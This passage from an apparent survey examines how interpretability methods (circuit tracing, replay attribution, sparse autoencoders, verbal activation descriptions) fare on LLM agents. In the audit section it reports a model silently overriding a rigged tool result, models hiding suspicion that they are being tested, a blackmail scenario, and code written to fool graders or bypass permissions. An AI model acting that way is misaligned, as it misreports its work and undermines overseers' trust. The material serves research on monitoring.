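A tool can also change how a model uses information that it would otherwise get in the prompt. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) edited the charts of cancer patients, for example by deleting a record of surgery, and checked whether six models changed their treatment recommendations accordingly. The model either had the chart in its prompt or worked in a ReAct loop and read the chart through a tool, one section at a time.

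The test used up to 100 edits per model, all to the patient's surgical history. A reply scored 1 if the recommendation changed correctly and 0.5 if the model acknowledged the edit but recommended the same treatment. The table shows average scores as percentages and the share of replies that scored 1.

| Model | Score, chart in prompt | Score, chart through tool | Correct change, prompt | Correct change, tool |
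|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0 | 27.3 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 6.5 | 23.5 | 2% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.5 | 23.5 | 2% | 8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.5 | 16.0 | 4% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3% | 0% |

Five of the six scores rose, by 2.5 to 20.3 points. But much of the gain came from models acknowledging the edit without acting on it, and only three models made correct changes more often. GPT-5.4 didn't improve, although it read mostly the same sections as the others.

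Of the 49 surgery cases that medical professionals checked, 29 were judged medically incoherent by at least one reviewer. A model that rightly ignored an impossible edit scored zero. Turk's automatic edits also sometimes left mentions of the deleted surgery in other notes. An agent that read only some sections, each cut to 8 kilobytes, could have missed the contradiction and scored higher as a result.

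The study measured only behaviour, so it can't show which mechanism changed. The tool condition differed in its prompt, how it divided the chart and how much text it returned. Perhaps a surgery record receives more attention in a short section than in a chart of 80,000 characters because there is less other text. Turk proposes giving the models the same retrieved sections without the agent loop, which would separate the effect of the text from that of the loop. Until someone does this and examines the activations, a finding that a surgery record has little influence in one long prompt shouldn't be assumed to hold for the agent.

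### True findings that no longer predict the system

None of this makes the original findings false. Nikankin and colleagues described how a model completes "226 − 68 =" without a calculator, and it still does so in the same way. But it doesn't follow that an assistant will get its arithmetic wrong if the neurons they identified fail. That inference assumes the model has no other source for the answer.

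Suppose the customer-service company edits its model's weights so that the model recalls a refund period of 14 days instead of 30. The edit works in tests without tools. But the assistant reads the refund policy from a file in its memory directory that still lists 30 days, so it probably tells customers 30. The company understood the recall circuit correctly but mispredicted what the assistant would say. The finding becomes useful again if the file goes missing, because the model may then rely on what it recalls from its weights.

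The same reasoning applies to missing abilities. Without tools, a model that can't multiply large numbers sets a limit on what the system can do. With a calculator, the chance of a correct answer by that route is

P(call) × P(right arguments) × P(right result) × P(correct copying)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With values of 0.95, 0.98, 1 and 0.97, the system is right 90% of the time even if the model can't multiply at all.

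Tools can also make a system less accurate than its model alone. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026) told several older models to answer the same questions using only memory or only tools. From their counts, Groq's version of Llama 3 8B was right on 48.8% of questions from memory but only 11.9% with tools. GPT-4o was right on 76.9% from memory and 81.4% with tools, and choosing the better source for each question would have given 84.1%.

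Even if an interpretability result shows that a model lacks some piece of dangerous knowledge, an agent built on that model may be able to find the knowledge with a search and use it from the retrieved page. To rule this out, evaluators would have to test the model with the search tool connected.

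## Tracing an agent's action back through many steps

Suppose the customer-service assistant refunds an order when the customer only asked where the parcel was. A researcher could examine the model's activations during the single tool call that issued the refund. But by then the assistant may have read a policy file, looked up several orders and written notes to itself, and the cause could be anywhere in that history.

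Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that circuit methods rely on three assumptions that hold for short text tasks but not for agents.

### Three assumptions behind circuit methods

Localizability is the assumption that a few components, at a few token positions, produce the behaviour. Subject-verb agreement fits this assumption well. "The keys to the cabinet" continues with "are" and "The key to the cabinet" with "is", so researchers know which word to study and can trace its effect on the verb. But a web agent's next click depends on the task, the page, the available actions and its earlier actions, and often no single word determines it.

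Stationarity means that the inputs stay comparable. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Swapping the names gives a prompt of the same length whose answer is "John", so researchers can patch activations from one prompt into the other, position by position. An agent's context grows at every step and its actions change the page, so its prompts at steps 5 and 6 don't match position by position.

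The closed-system assumption is that the outcome depends only on the model. When a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", nothing outside the model affects whether the answer is right. But the same click by an agent can work before a website update and fail after it, even if the model's activations are identical.

This last objection is about outcomes more than actions, because the environment affects the model's next action only through the text it returns. A later version of the work, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026), keeps the first two assumptions and drops this one.

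The earlier version also notes that an error at step t may originate k steps earlier, even if every step in between executes properly. In one example, a user wants a footballer's World Cup statistics from espn.com. The agent searches for "Cristiano Ronaldo Portugal statistics", clicks on his name and lands on Wikipedia. The click works, but the search query never mentioned ESPN. If the agent then reported a figure from Wikipedia, a circuit analysis of that step might correctly explain how the model copied the figure but still miss the mistake.

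### Web agents that name missing page elements

The case study in both versions concerns web agents that try to use page elements that don't exist. The agent, an open model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked on live websites with tasks from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. Its prompt contained the task, up to three previous steps, a summary of the page, a list of available actions, and an instruction, in capitals, to choose only from that list. The model wrote a one-sentence thought and then an action. In 300 episodes it produced 2,071 actions, 32.6% of which were not on the list.

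In one episode, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, a used-car site. It tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", which was not in the list. Clicking "Shop" would have been a valid action. The researchers converted activations into word predictions layer by layer and found that, in such cases, the late layers favoured generic labels such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". They conclude that the model commits to a general strategy and then names an element that would suit it, whether or not the page has one.

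They looked for the components responsible by adding noise to one attention head at a time, or amplifying one feedforward block tenfold, on steps where the model had chosen a valid action. Most of these changes had little effect. Some produced invalid actions, but these included gibberish, such as a code followed by a long row of zeros, unlike the plausible actions the model usually invents.

The researchers then adjusted groups of components together. They also trained linear probes to detect hallucinated actions and used the probes' weights as steering vectors. A probe at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. The table shows how many hallucinated actions each intervention turned into valid ones, and how many valid actions it turned into hallucinated ones.

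| Intervention | Hallucinated actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Triple all heads in layer 22, halve feedforward blocks 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| Triple the ten heads most sensitive to noise, halve feedforward blocks 13, 15 and 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Steer at the end of the prompt, layer 18 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Steer where the model starts to name the element, layer 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
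| Same vector, with the action list in a different format | 58.1% | 7.0% |

The first row shows the best of more than 40 combinations of components. At those rates, the share of hallucinated actions would fall only from 32.6% to about 31%, because there are twice as many valid actions to break as hallucinated ones to fix.

### Why the patching result stops short of an explanation

To find out which part of the prompt led the model to write "Search", Aghzal and colleagues took cases where it had done so and applied the corrupt-and-restore method of the Space Needle experiment to one part at a time. The probability of "Search" was 0.67 with noise on the task description and 0.33 with noise on the action list. In the action-list case, restoring a single activation at layer 27 raised the probability by 0.36. The action list therefore influences the model's choice even when the model names something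 that isn't on it.

Tracing an agent's action to its action list doesn't show what to change in the list, because the list can contain many entries and the model may be responding to their number, their wording or the absence of a suitable one. In factual recall, by contrast, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", so the patching result suggests a way to control the answer.

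The recovery at layer 27 is also weaker evidence than it seems. The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0, so layer 27 is the last. If the restored position is the one from which the model predicts "Search", as it appears to be, restoring it would bring back the original prediction almost by definition. Restoring the output of attention or a feedforward block alone recovered at most 0.075. The useful evidence is therefore the drop caused by the noise, which identifies an important part of the prompt but not a location in the network.

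The part of the prompt that the model relies on varies from step to step. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element earlier. When the researchers corrupted the action list in these cases, the model could still recover its choice from the history. An analysis of only the other half would identify the list as the source of the choice, which would be wrong for the steps that reuse an element.

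### Does the evidence show a distributed cause?

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread over many components and positions. The weak effects of their interventions are poor evidence for this, because multiplying a feedforward block by ten or tripling every head in a layer changes much more than the decision. They also counted any action missing from the list as hallucinated, so the failures could include miscopied codes as well as invented search boxes. If these errors have different causes, no single adjustment would fix most of them, even if each cause were confined to a few components.

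The steering result is better evidence against the broadest version of the claim. Many components may contribute to the decision, but changing one direction at one layer was enough to change it in most cases. A single vector also controlled the decision in the tool-call study's coding prompts, although that decision wasn't confined to a small circuit. Aghzal and colleagues reply that steering doesn't reveal which components or inputs produce the signal. That's true, but a company that only wants to prevent the error may not need that information.

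It would need to know whether the vector still works after a change to the scaffold. For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the JSON action list with a numbered one and kept the tasks and page elements the same. The probe became much less accurate, and the share of errors the vector fixed fell by 27 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with only 41 hallucinated test cases in the original format and 31 in the new one, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers also report no comparison with random vectors of the same length. An error counted as fixed if the new action was on the list, whether or not it helped with the task.

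*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* studies a decision that is unusually easy to analyse because it comes down to the first token of the output. The web agent's choice of a page element is harder to analyse because the agent writes a thought first, then a string of many tokens that must match one of the available actions. Context also matters, since even the tool-call vector lost some of its control in long agent conversations.

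The two studies also selected their cases differently. The tool-call researchers kept only pairs of prompts in which changing one verb switched the decision. Aghzal and colleagues tried to build pairs by deleting the chosen action from the list, but the model hallucinated in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the two runs chose the same action only 28% of the time, and the word overlap between their pages had fallen to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. They take this as evidence that clean comparisons are impossible, but in the 38% of cases where the model hallucinated, the two prompts are nearly identical and lead to different outcomes, so researchers could patch between them at the first step, before the runs diverge. Replacing the deleted entry with filler of the same length would keep the positions aligned.

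The case study also covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of failure. It analyzes each step separately, so it doesn't test the claim that an error can originate k steps earlier. The probe gives its early warning before the model writes the action, but within the same step.

### An error that begins with a correct note

Researchers can study earlier steps directly in a controlled environment. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a small file system in which an agent must archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. The agent occasionally receives a message that a file's lock has changed, but the message doesn't include the new state, so the agent has to work it out from the history.

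In 75 test cases, the agent correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a later event locked it. When Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning first, it moved the locked file in 31 cases if its earlier notes were still in the prompt and in 10 if they weren't. Many of these errors therefore depended on a note from an earlier step. Someone searching the transcript for the first mistake could easily overlook that note because it was correct when the model wrote it. With the notes still in the prompt, reasoning before acting reduced the errors from 31 to 21.

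Mouseli and Moayedi also constructed two histories that differed in the state of one lock. When they gave the agent reasoning written for the other history, the agent followed that reasoning even where its own history contradicted it. This experiment meets the stationarity requirement inside an agent task because the researchers control everything the agent reads.

They also found that the model's answers about a lock depended on different parts of the prompt than its actions did. A researcher who traced only what the model says about a file might therefore miss what determines whether it moves the file.

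### Scoring earlier steps by likelihood

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, trace an action without rerunning the agent. They reveal the history to the model one message at a time and measure how much each addition raises the probability of the action it eventually took:

gain of message i = log P(action | messages 1 to i) − log P(action | messages 1 to i − 1)

Suppose the log-probability of the refund rises from −9 to −3 when the model reads a file from memory. The file's gain is 6, so the refund has become about 400 times more likely. The researchers then delete individual sentences from the highest-scoring messages to see which sentences matter most. In an example similar to the company's refund, they trace the action to a memory recording that past refunds had earned high scores.

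The researchers tested the method on eight trajectories they had constructed. In 94% of cases, all five human annotators had marked the top-ranked sentence as a likely cause. This is encouraging, but the annotators were also judging from the transcript, so their agreement doesn't establish what caused the action.

The gain also depends on the order of the messages. If a policy file requires refunds for orders more than ten days late, and a later lookup shows that an order is twelve days late, most of the gain may go to the lookup even though both were necessary for the refund.

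### Replaying from a checkpoint

A more direct test is to return to an earlier step, change it and let the agent continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated back office where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. They collected 62 failed runs, with an average of 66 steps, from agents that rarely recovered when restarted. They then asked 13 other models to choose one step in each run and supply a replacement action. The original agent continued from there five times, and its success rate gave the score:

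causal repair = success with the replacement − success with the original action

When Canale and Soulis restarted the agent at random steps with its original action, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the second term, a useless diagnosis could therefore appear to have repaired more than a quarter of the failures.

The best model, Grok 4.7, had a causal repair score of 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model repaired. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to intervene at the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. An analysis that looked only at the end of these runs would therefore miss many places where a different action could have prevented the failure. On several older benchmarks with human labels, however, always naming the last step would be correct 67% to 96% of the time.

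One failed run shows why a successful repair doesn't identify a unique cause. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The table shows four of the proposed repairs.

| Step | Replacement action | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up one of the orders | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
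| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Change the amount of a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a corrected email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Both the first lookup at step 34 and the corrected email at step 43 helped, but with five attempts each, the comparison between them is rough. Canale and Soulis say that an effective intervention need not be at the earliest cause, so the result shows where an engineer could still save the run, but not necessarily where it first went wrong.

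Other methods make narrower changes. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from an agent's search results and replays the run from that point. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies, then replays the user's later messages, though a real user might have responded differently. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) resamples a step instead of deleting it, because deletion leaves the agent with an unnatural history.

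### Whether a replay is faithful

All of these methods require restoring the earlier state accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed sequence of actions and no language model. The restored copies all agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

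The snapshots had omitted the position of the random-number generator, so the copies met different tool failures from the original run. Saving that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem, and so would checking only the final result, which never changed. Canale and Soulis avoid this problem by using a deterministic environment and checking that each replay reproduces every recorded observation exactly. That approach isn't possible on live websites like those in the web-agent study.

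A researcher replaying an agent's run also has to distinguish the agent's memory from its effects on the world. If the assistant issued a mistaken refund at step 12, deleting that step from its context doesn't return the money. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, an experiment in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each one started from a correct repository and 36.5% when they inherited the results of their own earlier work. Editing only the agent's history would not measure this effect.

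The same distinction applies to summaries. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a study by Min and colleagues that rebuilt an agent's environment at 590 points where the scaffold had compacted the agent's history. The agent continued from each point with either the new summary or a less compacted history, so the researchers could separate any effect of the summary from changes to the environment. But they did not measure whether the rebuilt states matched the originals.

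### From a replayed step to the activations

These replay methods change text and actions rather than activations, so they can show that a memory file led to a refund but not how the model used the file. They could, however, provide the matched inputs that activation patching needs. To test the effect of context, *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) holds everything before a decision fixed and edits only the model's input at that decision. This allows a comparison between two versions of the same step instead of two diverging runs.

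In the company's refund case, suppose that replacing one line of the memory file with another of the same length makes the assistant answer the question instead of issuing a refund. Researchers could then patch activations between the two prompts to find where that line affects the decision. If the line influenced the decision through a note that the assistant wrote several steps later, they would also have to regenerate the note, because the original would still reflect the line.

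It is uncertain whether the extra work would improve on reading the transcript and replaying the run. In tests by Anthropic, agents with tools for reading activations predicted the effects of prompt edits no better than agents that had only the transcript.

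## Sparse autoencoders and verbal explanations on unfamiliar transcripts

Many tools for reading a model's activations are themselves trained networks, such as sparse autoencoders and, more recently, language models that learn to describe activations in words. Any of these tools can fail on an agent's transcript even if the model's representations haven't changed, because the transcript may not resemble the text the tool was trained on.

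### How a missing feature becomes reconstruction error

For each activation x, an SAE computes a list of feature strengths z and rebuilds the activation as Dz, where each column of D is one feature's direction. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, give the training objective:

minimise the average over tokens of ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

Here ‖x − Dz‖² is the reconstruction error, R(z) is a penalty for using features (typically the sum of their strengths), and λ is the penalty's weight. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of features per token.

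Learning a feature for a direction doesn't reduce an SAE's training loss if the direction never occurs in the training text. Suppose a model marks text from tool results by adding 5u to the activation, where u has length 1, and the SAE's training text contained no tool results. The SAE's closest feature responds to quoted documents and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u. If we ignore the sparsity penalty and all other features, the "quoted document" feature rises by 3 and a remainder of length 4 is left as reconstruction error (3² + 4² = 5²). A researcher reading the list of active features would see the "quoted document" feature but nothing that indicates a tool result. The activation still contains 5u, so a probe trained directly on activations could detect it.

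Several other features in the SAE's dictionary could together reproduce the rest of the activation, but the sparsity penalty discourages using so many. Unfamiliar text should therefore require more features, leave larger reconstruction errors, or both. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports this pattern in SAEs including one trained on chat conversations for Llama 3.1 8B. With little compute, a company with access to its model's activations could log the reconstruction error on agent transcripts as a warning that the text is unfamiliar to the SAE.

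A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features. Three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. When some features were more common than others, the best design recovered 43% of them and the rest recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Features specific to a new scaffold are likely to be rare in an SAE's training text, so the SAE would probably miss them.

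### SAE features on changed text

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on SAE features from Gemma 2 9B and compared them with classifiers trained on the model's raw activations. In eight tasks, they changed the test text, for example by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The raw-activation classifiers generally did better on the changed text.

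One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether the classifiers failed because they relied on irrelevant features. Removing those features raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than it had fallen when the text changed, so the failure came mostly from the relevant features.

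In another of their examples, one feature distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it mainly responded to punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a scaffold that trims trailing spaces could break this classifier. The raw-activation classifier also relied on punctuation, so avoiding SAEs wouldn't have solved the problem.

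New text can also combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways. An SAE's training text may contain refund policies and numbered file listings, but never a refund policy inside a numbered file listing. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied such combinations using synthetic activations built from known concepts. In their simplest example, the training data paired concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, and the SAEs failed on test data containing the new pair, 1 and 3.

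The information was still there, because a slower method that searches for the best combination of concepts separately for each input supported about 97% accuracy on new combinations when the researchers gave it the true directions. With the SAE's learned directions, the same search was not meaningfully better than the SAE itself. The main problem was therefore the learned directions, and more training data didn't fix it.

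Linear probes on raw activations also had trouble with new combinations of concepts. When a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, a probe can fit the familiar combinations perfectly and fail on new ones. The evidence for this so far comes from synthetic data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested real activations from two small models, where SAE features did about as well as raw activations or slightly worse. Those tests contained no new combinations, because no public benchmark holds combinations out of training.

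### What an SAE can miss in a long run

The SAE objective adds a separate penalty for each token and has no term that connects one token with the next. Lubana and colleagues show that this is equivalent to assuming that the features at different positions are independent:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

The objective also assumes that a token late in a text needs about as many features as an early one. Neither assumption held in the two models that Lubana and colleagues measured. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily with position, and the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of an activation's variance. When activations need more features than the SAE allows, it can assign different sets of features to two nearly identical activations. A change in the feature list late in a long run may therefore reflect the SAE's limits rather than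 a change in the model.

Lubana and colleagues also separated the parts of Gemma 2 2B's activations that change slowly over a text from those that change quickly. SAE features had a CKA similarity of 0.54 with the fast part and 0.35–0.37 with the slow part. They built an alternative that first predicts what it can from the context and uses sparse features only for the rest. Its predicted component had a similarity of 0.75 with the slow part.

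Slow-changing information probably matters a lot in agents. An agent may follow the same person's instructions, or conceal an earlier mistake, for thousands of tokens. An SAE can represent this information, because its input activations already contain information from the context and a feature can stay active across many tokens, but the training objective doesn't encourage features to do so. Lubana and colleagues' experiments used stories and other ordinary text, so nobody knows how much an SAE would miss in an agent transcript.

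### An SAE monitor for tool decisions

In *Beyond the Black Box* (May 2026), Tatsat and Shater used SAEs to monitor agents' decisions to call tools. They trained probes for two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, on trajectories from Nemotron, NVIDIA's tool-use dataset. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before each step and used public SAEs to convert the average into features. One probe predicted whether the step needed a tool, and another predicted whether the tool call would be low, medium or high risk.

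The tool-need probe on SAE features was right on 75.3% of held-out steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Probes on raw activations did better, at 81.8% and 81.0%. Tatsat and Shater prefer the SAE version because people can see which features contributed to a warning. But for GPT-OSS, the most important features have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", so the probe may partly be detecting the topic. Comparing it with a text-only classifier would help settle this, since such a classifier nearly matched the probes on Kamiński and colleagues' conversations.

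Tatsat and Shater then replayed 760 held-out episodes with GPT-OSS. The model failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 75.5% of these omissions (roughly 258 of 343). This could be valuable, because a log of tool calls doesn't show the calls a model should have made but didn't. But on the held-out test, the probe flagged 23% of the steps that needed no tool. At that rate, the replay would have produced about 200 false warnings alongside the roughly 258 correct ones.

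The researchers also applied the probes, without retraining them or adjusting their thresholds, to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark with different tools and formats.

| Result on BFCL | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model skipped a needed call | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| Model made an unneeded call | 56.3% | 98.5% |
| Model's choice matched the reference | 83.6% | 87.6% |
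| SAE probe matched the reference | 87.7% | 77.7% |
| Raw-activation probe matched the reference | 84.7% | 81.9% |

These numbers don't establish Tatsat and Shater's conclusion that the tool-need probe remains informative on BFCL. The model's error rates imply that about 88% of the steps needed a tool. A probe that always predicted "tool needed" would therefore match the reference about 88% of the time, as often as the SAE probe for GPT-OSS and 10 percentage points more often than the one for Gemma. Gemma itself called a tool at nearly every step and matched the reference 87.6% of the time. To show that the probe transfers, Tatsat and Shater would need to report its AUROC, or its detection and false-alarm rates separately.

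The risk probe's agreement with the reference fell on BFCL, from 90.3% to 46.6% for GPT-OSS and from 88.5% to 43.7% for Gemma. In one stock-trading episode, it rated all five steps high risk, including a request for an order's details, while the reference rated only one step high. Some of this disagreement may come from the reference, because Tatsat and Shater used a rough rule to assign risk levels to BFCL's tools.

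Their ablations test only the monitor. On ten steps per model, they set the most important features to zero and ran the probe again. Removing ten features changed the probe's answer on 4 of 10 steps for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed it on 1 of 10 for Gemma. The models' own activations stayed the same, so the experiment can't show whether these features influence tool calls. The earlier study of Qwen3-8B did test this by switching off features inside the model and counting its tool calls.

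### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the list of features with a short text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The verbalizer, V, turns an activation h into a description, and the reconstructor, W, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

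‖h − W(V(h))‖²

In the versions the researchers evaluated, the reconstruction explained 60% to 80% of the variance. The objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, they first trained the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation.

The descriptions often include false details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text, but they had no direct way to check claims about what the model believed.

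About 95% of the training text for the Claude NLAs was similar to pretraining text, and the rest came from post-training transcripts of earlier Claude models, so agent transcripts were a small part at most. Long transcripts are also a problem because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, which makes covering every token impractical once a transcript exceeds about ten thousand tokens. Some of the τ²-Bench prompts in the tool-call study were longer than that at a single decision point.

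Even so, Anthropic found NLAs useful in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer rather than the tool's output. A separate analysis based on SAE features also supported the conclusion that the model had calculated the answer early. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive.

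In the audit, the researchers also examined early training checkpoints that sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

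NLAs may also reveal when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never voiced the suspicion. Among 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote evaluation prompts to be more realistic, the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same.

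Those rewrites left the system prompts unchanged because these often contained tool descriptions and other scaffolding, so the experiment doesn't show how a different scaffold would affect the model's suspicion. Sampling can also miss much of the suspicion. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in words.

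### Activation oracles and nearby text

An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as whether the model knows that it is in an evaluation. The question makes the tool easier to direct, but the oracle can also base its answer on the question instead of the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording of the questions shifted scores by about 10%.

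*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* identifies a more basic problem in the publicly released oracles for Qwen3. Most of their training involved predicting the tokens near an activation, so an oracle can often succeed by paraphrasing nearby text. It can also answer from its own general knowledge. On three tasks where paraphrasing couldn't help, the oracles performed at or barely above chance. When they had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it, they gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. They had some success on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting steering before it affected the model's output.

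This confusion would arise easily with agent transcripts. If a memory file contains a refund policy and the assistant issues a refund, an oracle could output that the model is thinking about the refund policy just by repeating the file. A useful check is to prompt the oracle with the same question without the activation. If the answer is equally good, the activation contributed nothing to it.

### Testing explanations with prompt edits

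*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test, mentioned in the previous section, of whether these tools help to explain behaviour. The test assumes that a good explanation should help someone predict what happens when the prompt changes, so researchers don't have to decide what a model really thinks. In one example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the mistake.

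An automated investigator found thousands of unexpected behaviours like this one and tested edits to the prompts. Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Another model, the predictor, then estimated the probability that each claim was true, using either the transcript alone or the transcript plus the results of up to five queries to one activation-reading tool. The table gives AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

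| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's considerably worse. The researchers varied the number of queries and tokens per query, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings, but none of this helped. The result was the same when they studied Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma.

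The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 sampled true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints of a causal link were more common for true claims than for false ones (47% compared with 30%), but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by only 0.001.

One of the failures involved tools. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, without naming a channel, and Gemma requested the goals for a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default value in the description of a different tool, and changing the default eliminated the behaviour. With only the transcript, the predictor identified where the name came from and gave a probability of 0.56 that the edit would matter. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's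 descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor lowered that probability to 0.32.

The tools may still help suggest explanations, but the evidence for this is also weaker than it looks. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours from the NLA research to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. For the rigged calculator, both models guessed the NLA's explanation first in all ten attempts.

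Anthropic's test provides little evidence about unfamiliar transcripts. About 91% of its prompts came from ordinary chats and about 9% from transcripts with system prompts or tools, and all of them were fairly short. So the test mostly showed the interpretability tools failing to help on text where they should work best. They might do even worse on long agent runs, or they might help more because a long transcript is harder to interpret by reading alone.

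Karvonen and colleagues give two reasons for caution in applying their result to audits. Most of the behaviours they tested were simple, such as coding mistakes, while audits deal with more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more clearly. Auditors also often make claims about what a model believed rather than what it would have done under a different prompt.

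They partly answer the second point. An audit finding that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them had it viewed this as illegitimate, which is a claim about a different situation. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive. They also note that most of Anthropic's published audit cases have no comparison with an investigator who only read the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

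### What an audit before release supports

Developers choose the scaffolds for a pre-release audit, but customers then give the same model different instructions, tools and memory. Evidence that a behaviour exists is more likely to stay valid after this change than evidence that it doesn't. The rigged-calculator test shows that Claude Opus 4.6 can override a tool's result without saying so. This may be more or less common in another scaffold, but customers have good reason to check for it. Findings from early checkpoints, such as the unexpected replies in Russian, are less relevant because later training may have removed the behaviour.

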